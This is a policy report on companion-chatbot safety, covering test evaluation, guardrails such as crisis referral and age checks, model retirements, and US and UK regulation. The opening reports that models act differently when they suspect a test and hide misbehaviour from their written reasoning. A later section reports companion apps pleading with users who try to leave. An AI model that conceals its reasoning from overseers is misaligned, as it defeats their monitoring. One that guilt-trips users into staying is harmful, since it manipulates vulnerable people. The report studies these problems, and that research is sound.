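If a model may behave differently in a test, researchers could instead try to examine how it produces its replies. The easiest way is to read its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. Astra could also do more without writing any reasoning.

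Interpretability researchers instead study a model's internal numbers and can strengthen or suppress patterns in them, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. When Anthropic suppressed patterns associated with suspecting a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, an effect that an ordinary test score could not have revealed.

The method could help with wellbeing too. If researchers found a pattern that appears when a model detects distress, they could check whether it appears in the Oxford conversations with scattered cues. If it did, the model would be detecting the distress without acting on it, and its maker could try to change how it responds. If not, the maker would have to improve detection first. But researchers can look only for patterns they have thought of, and nobody can yet predict from a model's numbers everything it might say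 to a lonely teenager.

For now, companies have to hope that good behaviour learned in training carries over to situations they have not tested. The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero in a quite different test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

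Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, was more pessimistic. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carry over much better than others.

A company that trains its chatbot on open statements of suicidal intent may get an excellent score when it tests it on similar statements, yet learn little about how the chatbot responds to a user who mentions poor sleep while asking for a recipe. An auditor could measure this by testing the model on two sets of conversations, one similar to its training material and one quite different. A much lower score on the second set would suggest that the good behaviour had not carried over. To choose the two sets,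 the auditor would need to know what the company had trained the model on, which companies seldom disclose in detail.

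## Do the required guardrails work, and what do they cost?

Even a model that does well in tests will sometimes respond badly, so lawmakers also require guardrails around the conversation. By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and those of New York, California and Hawaii were in force, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws typically require disclosures, crisis protocols and safeguards for minors. Researchers have tested few of these measures on people who use chatbots, so much of the evidence comes from gambling, video games, social media and suicide prevention.

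### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

Legislators hope that regular reminders that a chatbot is a machine will make users less attached to it. In an opinion paper published in early 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that most people with a companion chatbot already know it is a machine. They found "no indication" that reminders discourage attachment, according to The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026). Knowing that a chatbot is a machine may even strengthen the bond, because people confide more in something they believe cannot judge them.

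A reminder may also hurt someone who talks to a chatbot because they have nobody else. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* explains that the risk probably depends on the subject of the conversation. A notice that is harmless during a chat about homework could be painful just after a user has described being lonely, but New York's notice appears every three hours whatever the subject. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo based these warnings on related research. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned companion users to months with or without reminders, so the harms and benefits of reminders are about equally untested.

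Reminders might be more useful to people who believe a chatbot is conscious. But in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbots often claimed to have feelings or consciousness. One notice every three hours is unlikely to outweigh hundreds of messages to the contrary, so training the model not to make such claims would probably help more.

### Break reminders and time limits

A break reminder interrupts someone who has lost track of time and lets them decide whether to go on. A reminder that appears after three hours reaches only very heavy users, who may be the people most in need of a break and the hardest to persuade to take one. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, nobody averaged more than 28 minutes of ChatGPT a day, so such a reminder would rarely have appeared. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists earlier designs for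 other software, including a message that interrupts an app after 20 minutes and asks whether to exit or continue. A chatbot reminder after 20 minutes would reach many more people but also annoy more of them.

Gambling companies have tested similar messages on a large scale. Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied 1.6 million sessions on an online slot machine that showed a message after 1,000 consecutive games. With a plain message, 0.67% of the players who saw it stopped at once. With added text explaining how few people play that long and correcting common mistaken beliefs about gambling, the share roughly doubled to 1.39%, but nearly 99% of players still carried on. On social media, TikTok found that its time-limit tool cut teenagers' average use only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024.

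These results suggest that a dismissible notice will change chatbot users' behaviour only slightly, though someone enjoying a conversation might be easier or harder to interrupt than a gambler chasing losses.

A compulsory time limit, like the one in China's mode for minors, is harder to ignore. China has limited children's video gaming since 2019, at first to 90 minutes on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than 7 billion hours of play and found no evidence that heavy gaming fell after the limit took effect. Their data covered one part of the industry and did not identify players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden an effect on children. A time limit on chatbots could also end a conversation in which someone is asking for help.

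### Memory, persona and the freedom to leave

Limiting what a chatbot remembers might weaken users' attachment to it, since shared history is part of what makes it feel like a friend. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends letting users delete memories and reset the relationship. No one appears to have tested whether this reduces dependence. A short memory would make distress that builds over several days harder to detect, because the chatbot could not connect a remark on Monday about not sleeping with one on Thursday about feeling worthless. A company could store safety signals separately from the details the chatbot uses in conversation, but it would then be keeping sensitive information that the user thought was gone.

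The evidence on the chatbot's persona is better. In a field experiment on a language-model platform, *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) found that a relational persona increased sessions by about 7% and the total time spent in them by about 11%. A rule requiring a more neutral persona might therefore reduce use by roughly a tenth. That is more than TikTok's reminders achieved, though reducing use does not necessarily reduce harm.

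China's measures protect users' freedom to leave a conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, with replies such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" De Freitas argues that these replies work by making the user feel responsible for a companion in distress. In an experiment described in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), 1,161 adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then received either a manipulative or an ordinary reply to their goodbye. De Freitas reports that the manipulative replies significantly increased engagement among members of the general public.

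Those participants had only just started using the chatbot, so the experiment does not show how long-term users would react or whether the extra minutes hurt anyone. But users would lose very little if such replies were prohibited, because they could keep the same companion, memory and conversations without the pressure to stay.

### Crisis referral

A referral is useful only if the software recognises the danger, the user contacts the helpline and the helpline helps them. Helplines probably do help. Gould and colleagues (2007) found that suicidal callers to American crisis lines became less suicidal during the call, although the study had no comparison group and the callers had already decided to ring.

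The closest thing to a trial of automated referral took place on Koko, an online peer-support service. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) used software to identify people who seemed to be in crisis, then randomly assigned some to an ordinary referral and others to a short automated exchange about their reasons for not using crisis services. A few hours later, people who had the exchange were 23% more likely to say they had used a crisis service. The study relied on self-reports, and because it compared two kinds of referral, it cannot show how much a helpline number alone helps.

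The result matters because the American laws require a referral but not a persuasive one. Suppose, with invented figures except for Koko's 23%, that 1,000 users of a chatbot are having suicidal thoughts and 600 of them write something the software could recognise. If it shows a helpline number to 80% of those 600, and a tenth of those who see it make contact, 48 people reach the helpline. Showing the number to all 600 would raise this to 60. Improving the referral by Koko's 23%, with no change in detection, would raise it to 59. A regulator that checks only whether the number appears could therefore miss about half of the possible improvement.

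Unnecessary referrals are the main known side effect. Users who often see irrelevant warnings, like those ChatGPT gave in reply to prompts about ADHD, may stop reading them. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine many referrals, which suggests that repeating them doesn't guarantee they will work.

### Does crisis detection come too late?

Vecchione and colleagues argue that crisis safeguards address acute danger but largely miss reliance that deepens over weeks of ordinary use. By the time a user writes something alarming, the chatbot may be the first place they turn for comfort, and a referral then comes when they least want to go elsewhere. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) makes a similar argument and proposes that chatbots notify users when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support, and that companies exclude such conversations from their engagement metrics.

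Some evidence suggests that reliance can form within weeks. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* cites a month-long OpenAI study in which routine conversation with a general-purpose assistant shifted people's preferences for emotional support towards AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar shift in where people wanted to take personal problems after three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot. But neither study followed people into a crisis, so it remains unknown whether dependence usually precedes a crisis or whether dependent users are more likely to ignore a referral.

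Some people are already in crisis when they first open a chatbot, and for them crisis detection does not come late. The argument that detection comes too late is therefore a reason to add earlier safeguards rather than to drop crisis referral. A notice that the conversation has become personal may be too weak a safeguard, since the people Vecchione and colleagues followed seldom stopped using a chatbot once they realised how much they relied on it.

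### Refusing to continue

Companies have chatbots refuse some requests to avoid giving dangerous information or encouraging a dangerous plan. Tests can show that a model refuses when it should, but they do not measure what the user does next.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can itself do harm. A distressed person confides in a chatbot and comes to feel understood. Then a safety rule replaces the warm replies with a stock message such as "I can't continue this conversation". The person feels rejected or ashamed, perhaps when they most need help, and becomes less willing to ask anyone else for it.

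This argument rests mainly on reasoning. Ni and Yang draw on attachment theory and the ethics of psychotherapy, where ending treatment suddenly counts as abandonment. Their chatbot evidence consists of users' accounts, including one anonymised social media post, and they describe their article as a conceptual framework rather than an empirical study. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a comparable case, in which someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot felt rejected when an update made it more distant, and stopped using it. Such accounts show that the reaction occurs, but not how common it is or whether a refusal has ever made someone less likely to seek help.

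Ni and Yang propose a gradual refusal instead. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis, acknowledge the person's distress, say plainly which limit now applies, and offer at least two safe options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. Much of this is sensible and easy to implement. But their script ends with the chatbot telling the user that "we can keep building on what's working for you" next time, which could encourage the dependence that other guardrails are meant to prevent.

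A company could test the idea by randomly assigning users to an abrupt or a gradual refusal, giving both groups the same crisis information, and later asking whether they had contacted anyone. Every user would get a referral, so the trial should be easier to justify than one that withheld help.

### Age assurance

There is far more evidence on whether age assurance identifies children than on whether it keeps them away from harm. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST reported that software that estimates age from a face was wrong by 3.1 years on average, down from 4.3 years in 2014 on the same photographs. If errors of that size follow a bell curve centred on the true age, about 30% of 16-year-olds would pass as adults. Requiring people to look at least 25 would let through only about 1% of 16-year-olds, but about 90% of 20-year-olds would have to prove their age another way. Newer systems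 may be more accurate, but they face the same trade-off.

New York will soon rely heavily on age assurance. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed S 9051, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot interacts with a minor. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, companies will have to use several methods of age assurance, including at least one that doesn't depend on a government identity document, and delete the age data afterwards. Using several methods should produce fewer mistakes than using one, unless a child only has to pass the easiest.

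There is hardly any evidence on whether age assurance keeps children from harm. A study would have to follow children who lost access to a chatbot and compare them with similar children who kept it, and researchers have not yet published one.

### Replika, GPT-4o and Character.AI

Guardrails that change a chatbot also take something away from people who liked it as it was. In the best-documented case, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika on 3 February 2023 to stop processing Italians' data because minors could reach sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users the day before began replying "let's change the subject".

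*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts in Replika's Reddit communities from before and after the change.

| Posts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with terms linked to poor mental health | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts that mention a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

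The mood of the posts did not worsen in this way in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the season and ordinary dislike of updates do not explain the change. Posts stayed unusually negative for nearly a month. But upset people post more, and the fivefold rise in the mental health measure comes from only 63 posts, each of which could be counted for a phrase like "I feel alone". The researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Of these, 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle and 32 attributed it to the changes in Replika. Some users were evidently distressed, but the study cannot show what share. In March the company let existing users restore the old version.

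OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back after protests, and retired it for good on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. De Freitas reports that Replika's change provoked more sadness and more talk of total loss than GPT-4o's replacement in August did, unsurprisingly, since most people use ChatGPT for practical tasks. Even so, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found that about 27% of 1,482 protest posts collected in August expressed emotional attachment, twice the share that mentioned relying on the model for work.

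*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the protest until the end of March 2026 and gathered 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Posting peaked around the final retirement, so two weeks' notice did not prevent a backlash, though users may also have remembered that protesting had worked in August. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship and 29% cited users' rights. The posts came from a few thousand motivated people among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, and neither Lai nor Wu measured anyone's health.

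Character.AI may provide a harsher test if its bankruptcy ends in closure, a possibility the company raised in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The service had about 20 million monthly users in 2025, according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026). If one in a thousand reacted badly to a closure, a rate chosen only for illustration, 20,000 people would need help at about the same time. When the smaller companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, some users held digital funerals.

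### What withdrawal means for bans and recalls

Grief over losing a chatbot is a harm of restriction, part of the *C* in the earlier decision rule, and regulators have usually left it out. It does not by itself justify keeping a dangerous chatbot in service. The harm is probably small for most users. When Zhao and colleagues paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, the users became, if anything, slightly less lonely. But they had volunteered, they knew when they could return, and few used ChatGPT for companionship. The harm falls mainly on a minority of attached users, who may also be the people the restriction is meant to protect.

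The way a service ends seems to affect how users cope. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts about endings in five Reddit communities and found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure, while people who thought a change might be reversed tended to keep trying to repair their companion. Those who chose to leave were probably readier to do so, so the comparison does not prove that choice caused the closure. The findings do suggest a drawback to restoring an old version under pressure, as Replika and OpenAI did, because users may then spend months hoping for another reversal.

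Some users called Character.AI's own ban on open-ended chat for minors "absolute hell", though Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban necessary. A regulator that orders a similar withdrawal could require the company to give notice of a firm date, let users save their conversations and tell them where to find human support. These steps are inexpensive and might help, but nobody has tested them. They would also delay protection, so a product that poses an immediate danger should be withdrawn at once, with support offered afterwards.

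Penalties under New York's new law could include shutting down a chatbot and destroying data, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). If that data included saved conversations, users would lose both the chatbot and their record of the relationship, and researchers would lose evidence of what went wrong. A court could avoid both problems by letting users download their conversations first and preserving a secure copy for investigators.

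### Do users move to less restricted apps?

The protests over GPT-4o show little sign of users switching to other chatbots. Wu found that only 2.3% of classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives. Lai also found few accounts of switching, and suggests that users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model. But this evidence probably understates switching, because people who had happily moved to another chatbot had little reason to post under a hashtag demanding GPT-4o's return.

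Laws on pornography provide a clearer warning that users may move to services that don't comply. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared American states that required age checks with states that did not. Searches for the largest website that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest one that did not comply rose by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The study counted searches by people of all ages, so it cannot show how many teenagers switched. An AI companion with months of shared history is also harder to replace than a video site, but a new user has no such history and can start with the least restricted app.

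Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia and Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for minors would make good natural experiments. Researchers could compare downloads and web traffic for less restricted companion apps in Australia and New Zealand before and after each change. If use of those apps rose by as much as use of the restricted service fell, the guardrail would have moved the risk to other apps without reducing it.

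### Compliance so far

There appear to be no published compliance rates for New York, California or Australia as of December 2026. No company has to report in California or Australia before 2027, and New York's 2025 law does not require regular reports.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's work on ChatGPT for Teens is the closest thing to a compliance test for the two American laws. The institute found that ChatGPT sometimes named no crisis hotline when a prompt about suicide or self-harm warranted a referral. If the laws cover ChatGPT, some of those replies might be violations, though a reply could comply by naming another crisis service. State officials could run a similar test every month with the same accounts and publish the results for each company. These tests would show whether the required messages appear, but the studies in the last column below would be needed to find out whether the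 messages help.

| Guardrail | Evidence that it works | Main side effect | Study that would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that the chatbot is a machine | Very weak, with no trial on companion users | May make lonely users feel worse | Randomly assign companion users to months with or without reminders |
| Break reminder | Weak, with tiny effects in gambling and social media | Interrupts useful conversations | Vary the timing at random and measure use, sleep and mood |
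| Limit on session length | Weak, with no visible effect on heavy gaming in China | May cut off someone who needs help | Trial of different limits, with an exception for crises |
| Limit on memory | None | Hides distress that builds up gradually | Randomly assign new users to a short or long memory |
| No pleading when a user leaves | Moderate for shorter conversations, none for wellbeing | Little known | Repeat the farewell experiment with long-term users |
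| Crisis referral | Moderate for persuasive referrals, weak for a bare helpline number | Unnecessary referrals that users learn to ignore | Compare several kinds of referral and track contact with services |
| Age assurance | Moderate for estimating age, none for children's wellbeing | Adults wrongly blocked and children moving to other apps | Follow children in places with and without the rule, across all apps |
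| Refusal to continue | Good for blocking some replies, none for what users do next | May feel like rejection | Compare abrupt and gradual refusals that give the same crisis information |

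## Who should write and enforce the rules?

Researchers haven't yet run most of the studies that would show which guardrails help, so the first rules will need revision. People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about policy because they trust different institutions to find out what is happening and act on it. Ambrose and Americans for Responsible Innovation both want chatbots to respond properly when a child mentions suicide. But Ambrose would leave most other guardrails to companies and parents, while Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks companies drop their promises when nobody can enforce them.

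### Which products a law covers

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in the year. Democrats had introduced 53% of them and Republicans 46%, so the subject doesn't divide the parties much. The bills vary widely in which products they cover. The forum found three influential ways of defining a companion chatbot: by what it can do, by how it behaves, and by what its maker designed or marketed it for. The table applies an example of each to three products.

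| Product | What it can do (California's SB 243) | How it behaves (New York's companion law) | What it is for (the federal GUARD Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Probably covered | Unclear | Probably not covered, though its design leaves room for argument |
| Romantic companion app | Covered | Covered | Covered, unless it passes as interactive fiction |
| Homework tutor | Possibly covered, if it is friendly and remembers the pupil | Probably not covered | Not covered |

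California's definition includes chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT can do both, and so can a homework tutor built on the same model, unless its maker has confined it to schoolwork. California exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, but the forum points out that one chatbot often serves several purposes, and many bills don't specify which one counts.

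New York's law lists three behaviours: remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three. ChatGPT does the first and third, but how often it asks about feelings may vary from one version to the next. An update could therefore bring it under the law without anyone at OpenAI intending it, and an inspector would have to test the chatbot just to find out whether the law applied. (New York's text also refers to what a system is designed to do, so the forum's categories overlap.)

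A definition based on purpose is easier for a company to apply, but also easier to avoid. Medical device law has the same weakness because it depends largely on what the maker claims.

The best definition of the AI systems covered depends on what the law requires. Providing crisis referrals is a small burden for a homework tutor, so a law that requires only referrals can safely use California's broad definition. A ban on use by minors needs a narrower definition, or children will lose access to homework tutors too. Ambrose recommends clear definitions with exemptions, which makes more sense for a ban than for a crisis protocol.

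None of the three definitions depends on what people actually use a product for. A law could be based on use, but legislators would have to decide whether to measure the share of users or the total number. Suppose 90% of a romantic app's 100,000 users confide in it, and 3% of a general-purpose assistant's billion users do. A law covering only services in which most users confide would apply to the app, where 90,000 people do so, but not to the assistant, where 30 million do.

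### The gap in the UK's Online Safety Act

Britain's Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, before most people had used a chatbot. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026) explains that the Act applies to search services and to services on which users post and share content. A chatbot that searches the web or lets users share its replies can therefore fall under the Act, while one that only generates its own replies does not.

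Peart and colleagues write that general-purpose assistants have until now fallen outside the Act's definitions. But the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says that the Act already covers some chatbots, and that chatbots with similar risks can come with different protections. ChatGPT can search the web, so it is probably at least partly covered. The EU also brought ChatGPT under its platform law because of the search function, which has little to do with why people confide in ChatGPT.

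In 2026 Ofcom began investigating X over sexualised images that the chatbot Grok had created, but because of this gap it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

By December 2026, ministers had the power to close this gap under that year's Crime and Policing Act but had not yet used it. On 8 December they opened a consultation that runs until 26 January 2027, and they plan to put regulations before Parliament later in 2027. The government is asking how to close the gap rather than whether to, according to *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). Companies brought under the Online Safety Act would have to assess and reduce the risk of their chatbots generating illegal material. Those that failed to could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

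These changes address illegal content, so they would do less for wellbeing. Encouraging someone to commit suicide is a crime in Britain, so the new duties would cover a chatbot that did so. But it isn't illegal to flatter a user, foster emotional dependence or overlook signs of distress. In the Oxford study, GPT-5.5 rarely met the support workers' standard when those signs were scattered, and the proposed duties would not require any improvement.

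Ofcom's record with older services also gives some reason for caution. The chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Online Safety Act's child safety duties took effect (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026, uncorrected transcript of evidence). Nine months may be too soon to judge, but bringing a service under the Act evidently does not guarantee quick results.

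### Industry influence on state bills

Companies know more than legislators about how their chatbots work, so legislators have good reason to consult them. But a company that helps write a law can shape its exemptions. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but differed from it in three ways that favoured companies.

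Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. Depending on how courts read the exemption, a teenager who mentioned suicide in the ChatGPT app would be entitled to a crisis referral, while one who wrote the same words to Meta's chatbot inside Instagram might not be. The exemption would help companies that already own popular services, such as Google and Meta, much more than a company whose main product is a chatbot.

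Second, the bills limited victims' ability to sue, and the strictest left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. Third, they narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child. Arizona's extra duties applied only to minors with accounts, which could leave out a child using a chatbot without one. Hawaii's applied only when the company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of the user's age.

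Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Google did not respond when Transformer asked about the exemptions and its part in the drafting. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted. The Chamber of Progress objected to Hawaii's test of knowledge, arguing that it could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about how people use chatbots.

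This evidence shows that Google tried to influence the bills, but not that it wrote them. States often copy each other's laws, so similar wording can spread without a company's help. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska had passed chatbot laws by June. Those laws did not necessarily come from these bills or keep the exemptions.

In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google argues that the federal government needs no new regulatory system for chatbots and proposes using existing laws, amended in some cases. It separates chatbots' "social and consumer safety issues" from the national security risks of the most advanced models. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticises this division as a way to decide which harms get special attention. Cyberattacks and emotional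 dependence can reasonably be treated differently, but calling emotional dependence a familiar problem assumes that existing law can handle it. That is doubtful because causation is difficult to prove in court.

Campaigners also draft bills for legislators. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) describes a model bill by the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay. More than 70 organisations had endorsed it, and legislators in Arizona and Vermont introduced bills based on it. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) says the bill would not outlaw chatbots. It would classify them as products, which would settle in the plaintiffs' favour one of the main disputes in the current lawsuits.

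The main difference is that these groups published their model under their own names. Legislators could hold companies to the same standard by disclosing who proposed each clause. Disclosure would not keep out bad exemptions, but opponents would know whom to question about them.

### What each enforcer can find out and do

A well-written law achieves little if nobody can detect violations. The table compares the main candidates for the job.

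| Enforcer | Main power | Expertise | Record on chatbots by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Sue for penalties and negotiate changes to products | Consumer law, with few technical staff | Suits against OpenAI and Character.AI |
| Private plaintiffs | Win compensation and obtain internal documents | Experts hired for each case | The *Garcia* settlement and dozens of suits against OpenAI |
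| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand information and impose long-lasting orders | Consumer law and economics | An inquiry in 2025 and subpoenas in 2026 |
| Health regulators | Keep a product off the market until its maker supplies evidence | Clinical trials | Little action on general-purpose assistants |
| European Commission | Inspect companies and fine them up to 6% of turnover | Platform law, with its own algorithm researchers | ChatGPT's designation as a search engine |

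State attorneys general moved early because they could use existing consumer protection laws. In a December 2025 letter, their national association demanded that developers adopt policies against replies that encourage delusions. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government took the letter to mean that more than 40 states were looking at chatbots. Kentucky sued Character.AI a month later, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* said other states could adapt the suit's legal theories.

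But many attorneys general lack the staff to do this regularly. Jai Jaisimha, who co-founded the Transparency Coalition, told Transformer that they often have to ask their legislatures for money. Most are also elected, so they have a reason to favour cases that voters will notice over cases about a slow increase in users' dependence on AI.

Private lawsuits don't need public funding, but plaintiffs' lawyers choose cases they can win. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) examined 284 lawsuits against businesses that use AI and found that claims about chatbots and wiretapping grew from 2 in 2021 to 30 in 2025. These suits concern what chatbots collect, not how they treat users. Lawyers favour them partly because California's wiretap law allows $5,000 per violation without proof of injury, while a family suing over a suicide has to prove what caused it. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety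 before Congress does* (2026) suggests that rulings could set safety standards in practice. That can happen only when a case reaches a ruling, and the defendants in *Garcia* settled before trial.

The FTC can get information without waiting for a lawsuit. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how the companies tested for harm before and after release, and how they made money from engagement. The FTC can demand these answers even from companies it doesn't suspect of breaking the law, which is useful here because outsiders lack data. Such an inquiry can lead to a public report but not directly to a penalty.

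In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The document requests cover broad topics, so it is unclear how much of the investigation concerns users' wellbeing.

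To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. For chatbots, researchers lack the evidence about harm and benefit needed to prove the first and third points. The FTC may therefore find it easier to allege deception, as the states have done.

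The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It seeks an order instead, which often lasts 20 years and may require regular outside assessments. If the company violates the order, the FTC can seek large penalties. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order. An order against a chatbot company could require independent audits, which few statutes do, but it would apply only to that company.

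Health regulators are better qualified to judge whether a chatbot helps or harms patients, but they mostly oversee products marketed with medical claims. The European Commission can investigate the largest services regardless of such claims, but it has been slow. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came almost two years after it opened the case and did not concern wellbeing.

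No enforcer in the table has both clinical expertise and power over the general-purpose assistants that most people confide in. Governments could fix this without creating a new agency. For example, an attorney general or the FTC could ask a health regulator to design the tests that a settlement requires and judge the results.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws and forbid states to pass new ones on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. A 2025 budget bill included a sweeping form of pre-emption, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it.

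President Trump then tried to discourage state laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. It also gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to identify "burdensome" state laws, and the FTC until the same date to say when federal law might override them (Ho, 2026, *78 State Chatbot Bills. 58 Lawsuits*).

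An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and this one did not stop states from passing new ones. Of the 11 states that Eichen and Leong list, all but California and New York passed their laws in 2026. The order also called for officials to draft a national law for Congress that would not override state protections for children. Congress does not have to keep that exception, which would not protect rules for adults, such as New York's requirement to refer suicidal users of any age to a crisis service.

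Members of Congress have since proposed several kinds of pre-emption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would bar states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models". It would probably still let states require chatbots to display a helpline number, since that rule concerns the finished product, but it might block a rule against training a model to encourage dependence.

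The same month, the White House was negotiating a broader deal to block state AI laws in return for federal laws on children's online safety, age verification and digital imitations of people, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By then, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer without reaching the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

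By 4 December some legislators had moved away from pre-emption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills on the most advanced models, including one by Trahan, and found that none would override stronger state laws. But these bills are mainly about dangerous capabilities. The SAFE BOTs Act, which the House has passed, threatens state chatbot laws more directly because it would displace state rules on children's use of chatbots. An exception for child safety in a general AI law would therefore not protect state rules from a federal law about child safety.

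Federal pre-emption can block lawsuits as well as state statutes. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law overriding state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked injury claims over devices that the FDA had fully approved. If Congress used similar wording for chatbots, families might lose claims like the Raines', even if legislators had meant only to stop states from setting different rules.

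### State experiments or one national rule

Supporters of a national rule argue that a child in a state without a chatbot law needs as much protection as one in California. By September 2026, only twelve states had companion chatbot laws. Supporters also argue that a single rule would spare small companies from studying dozens of state laws. A federal agency, they add, could afford technical staff that most states cannot.

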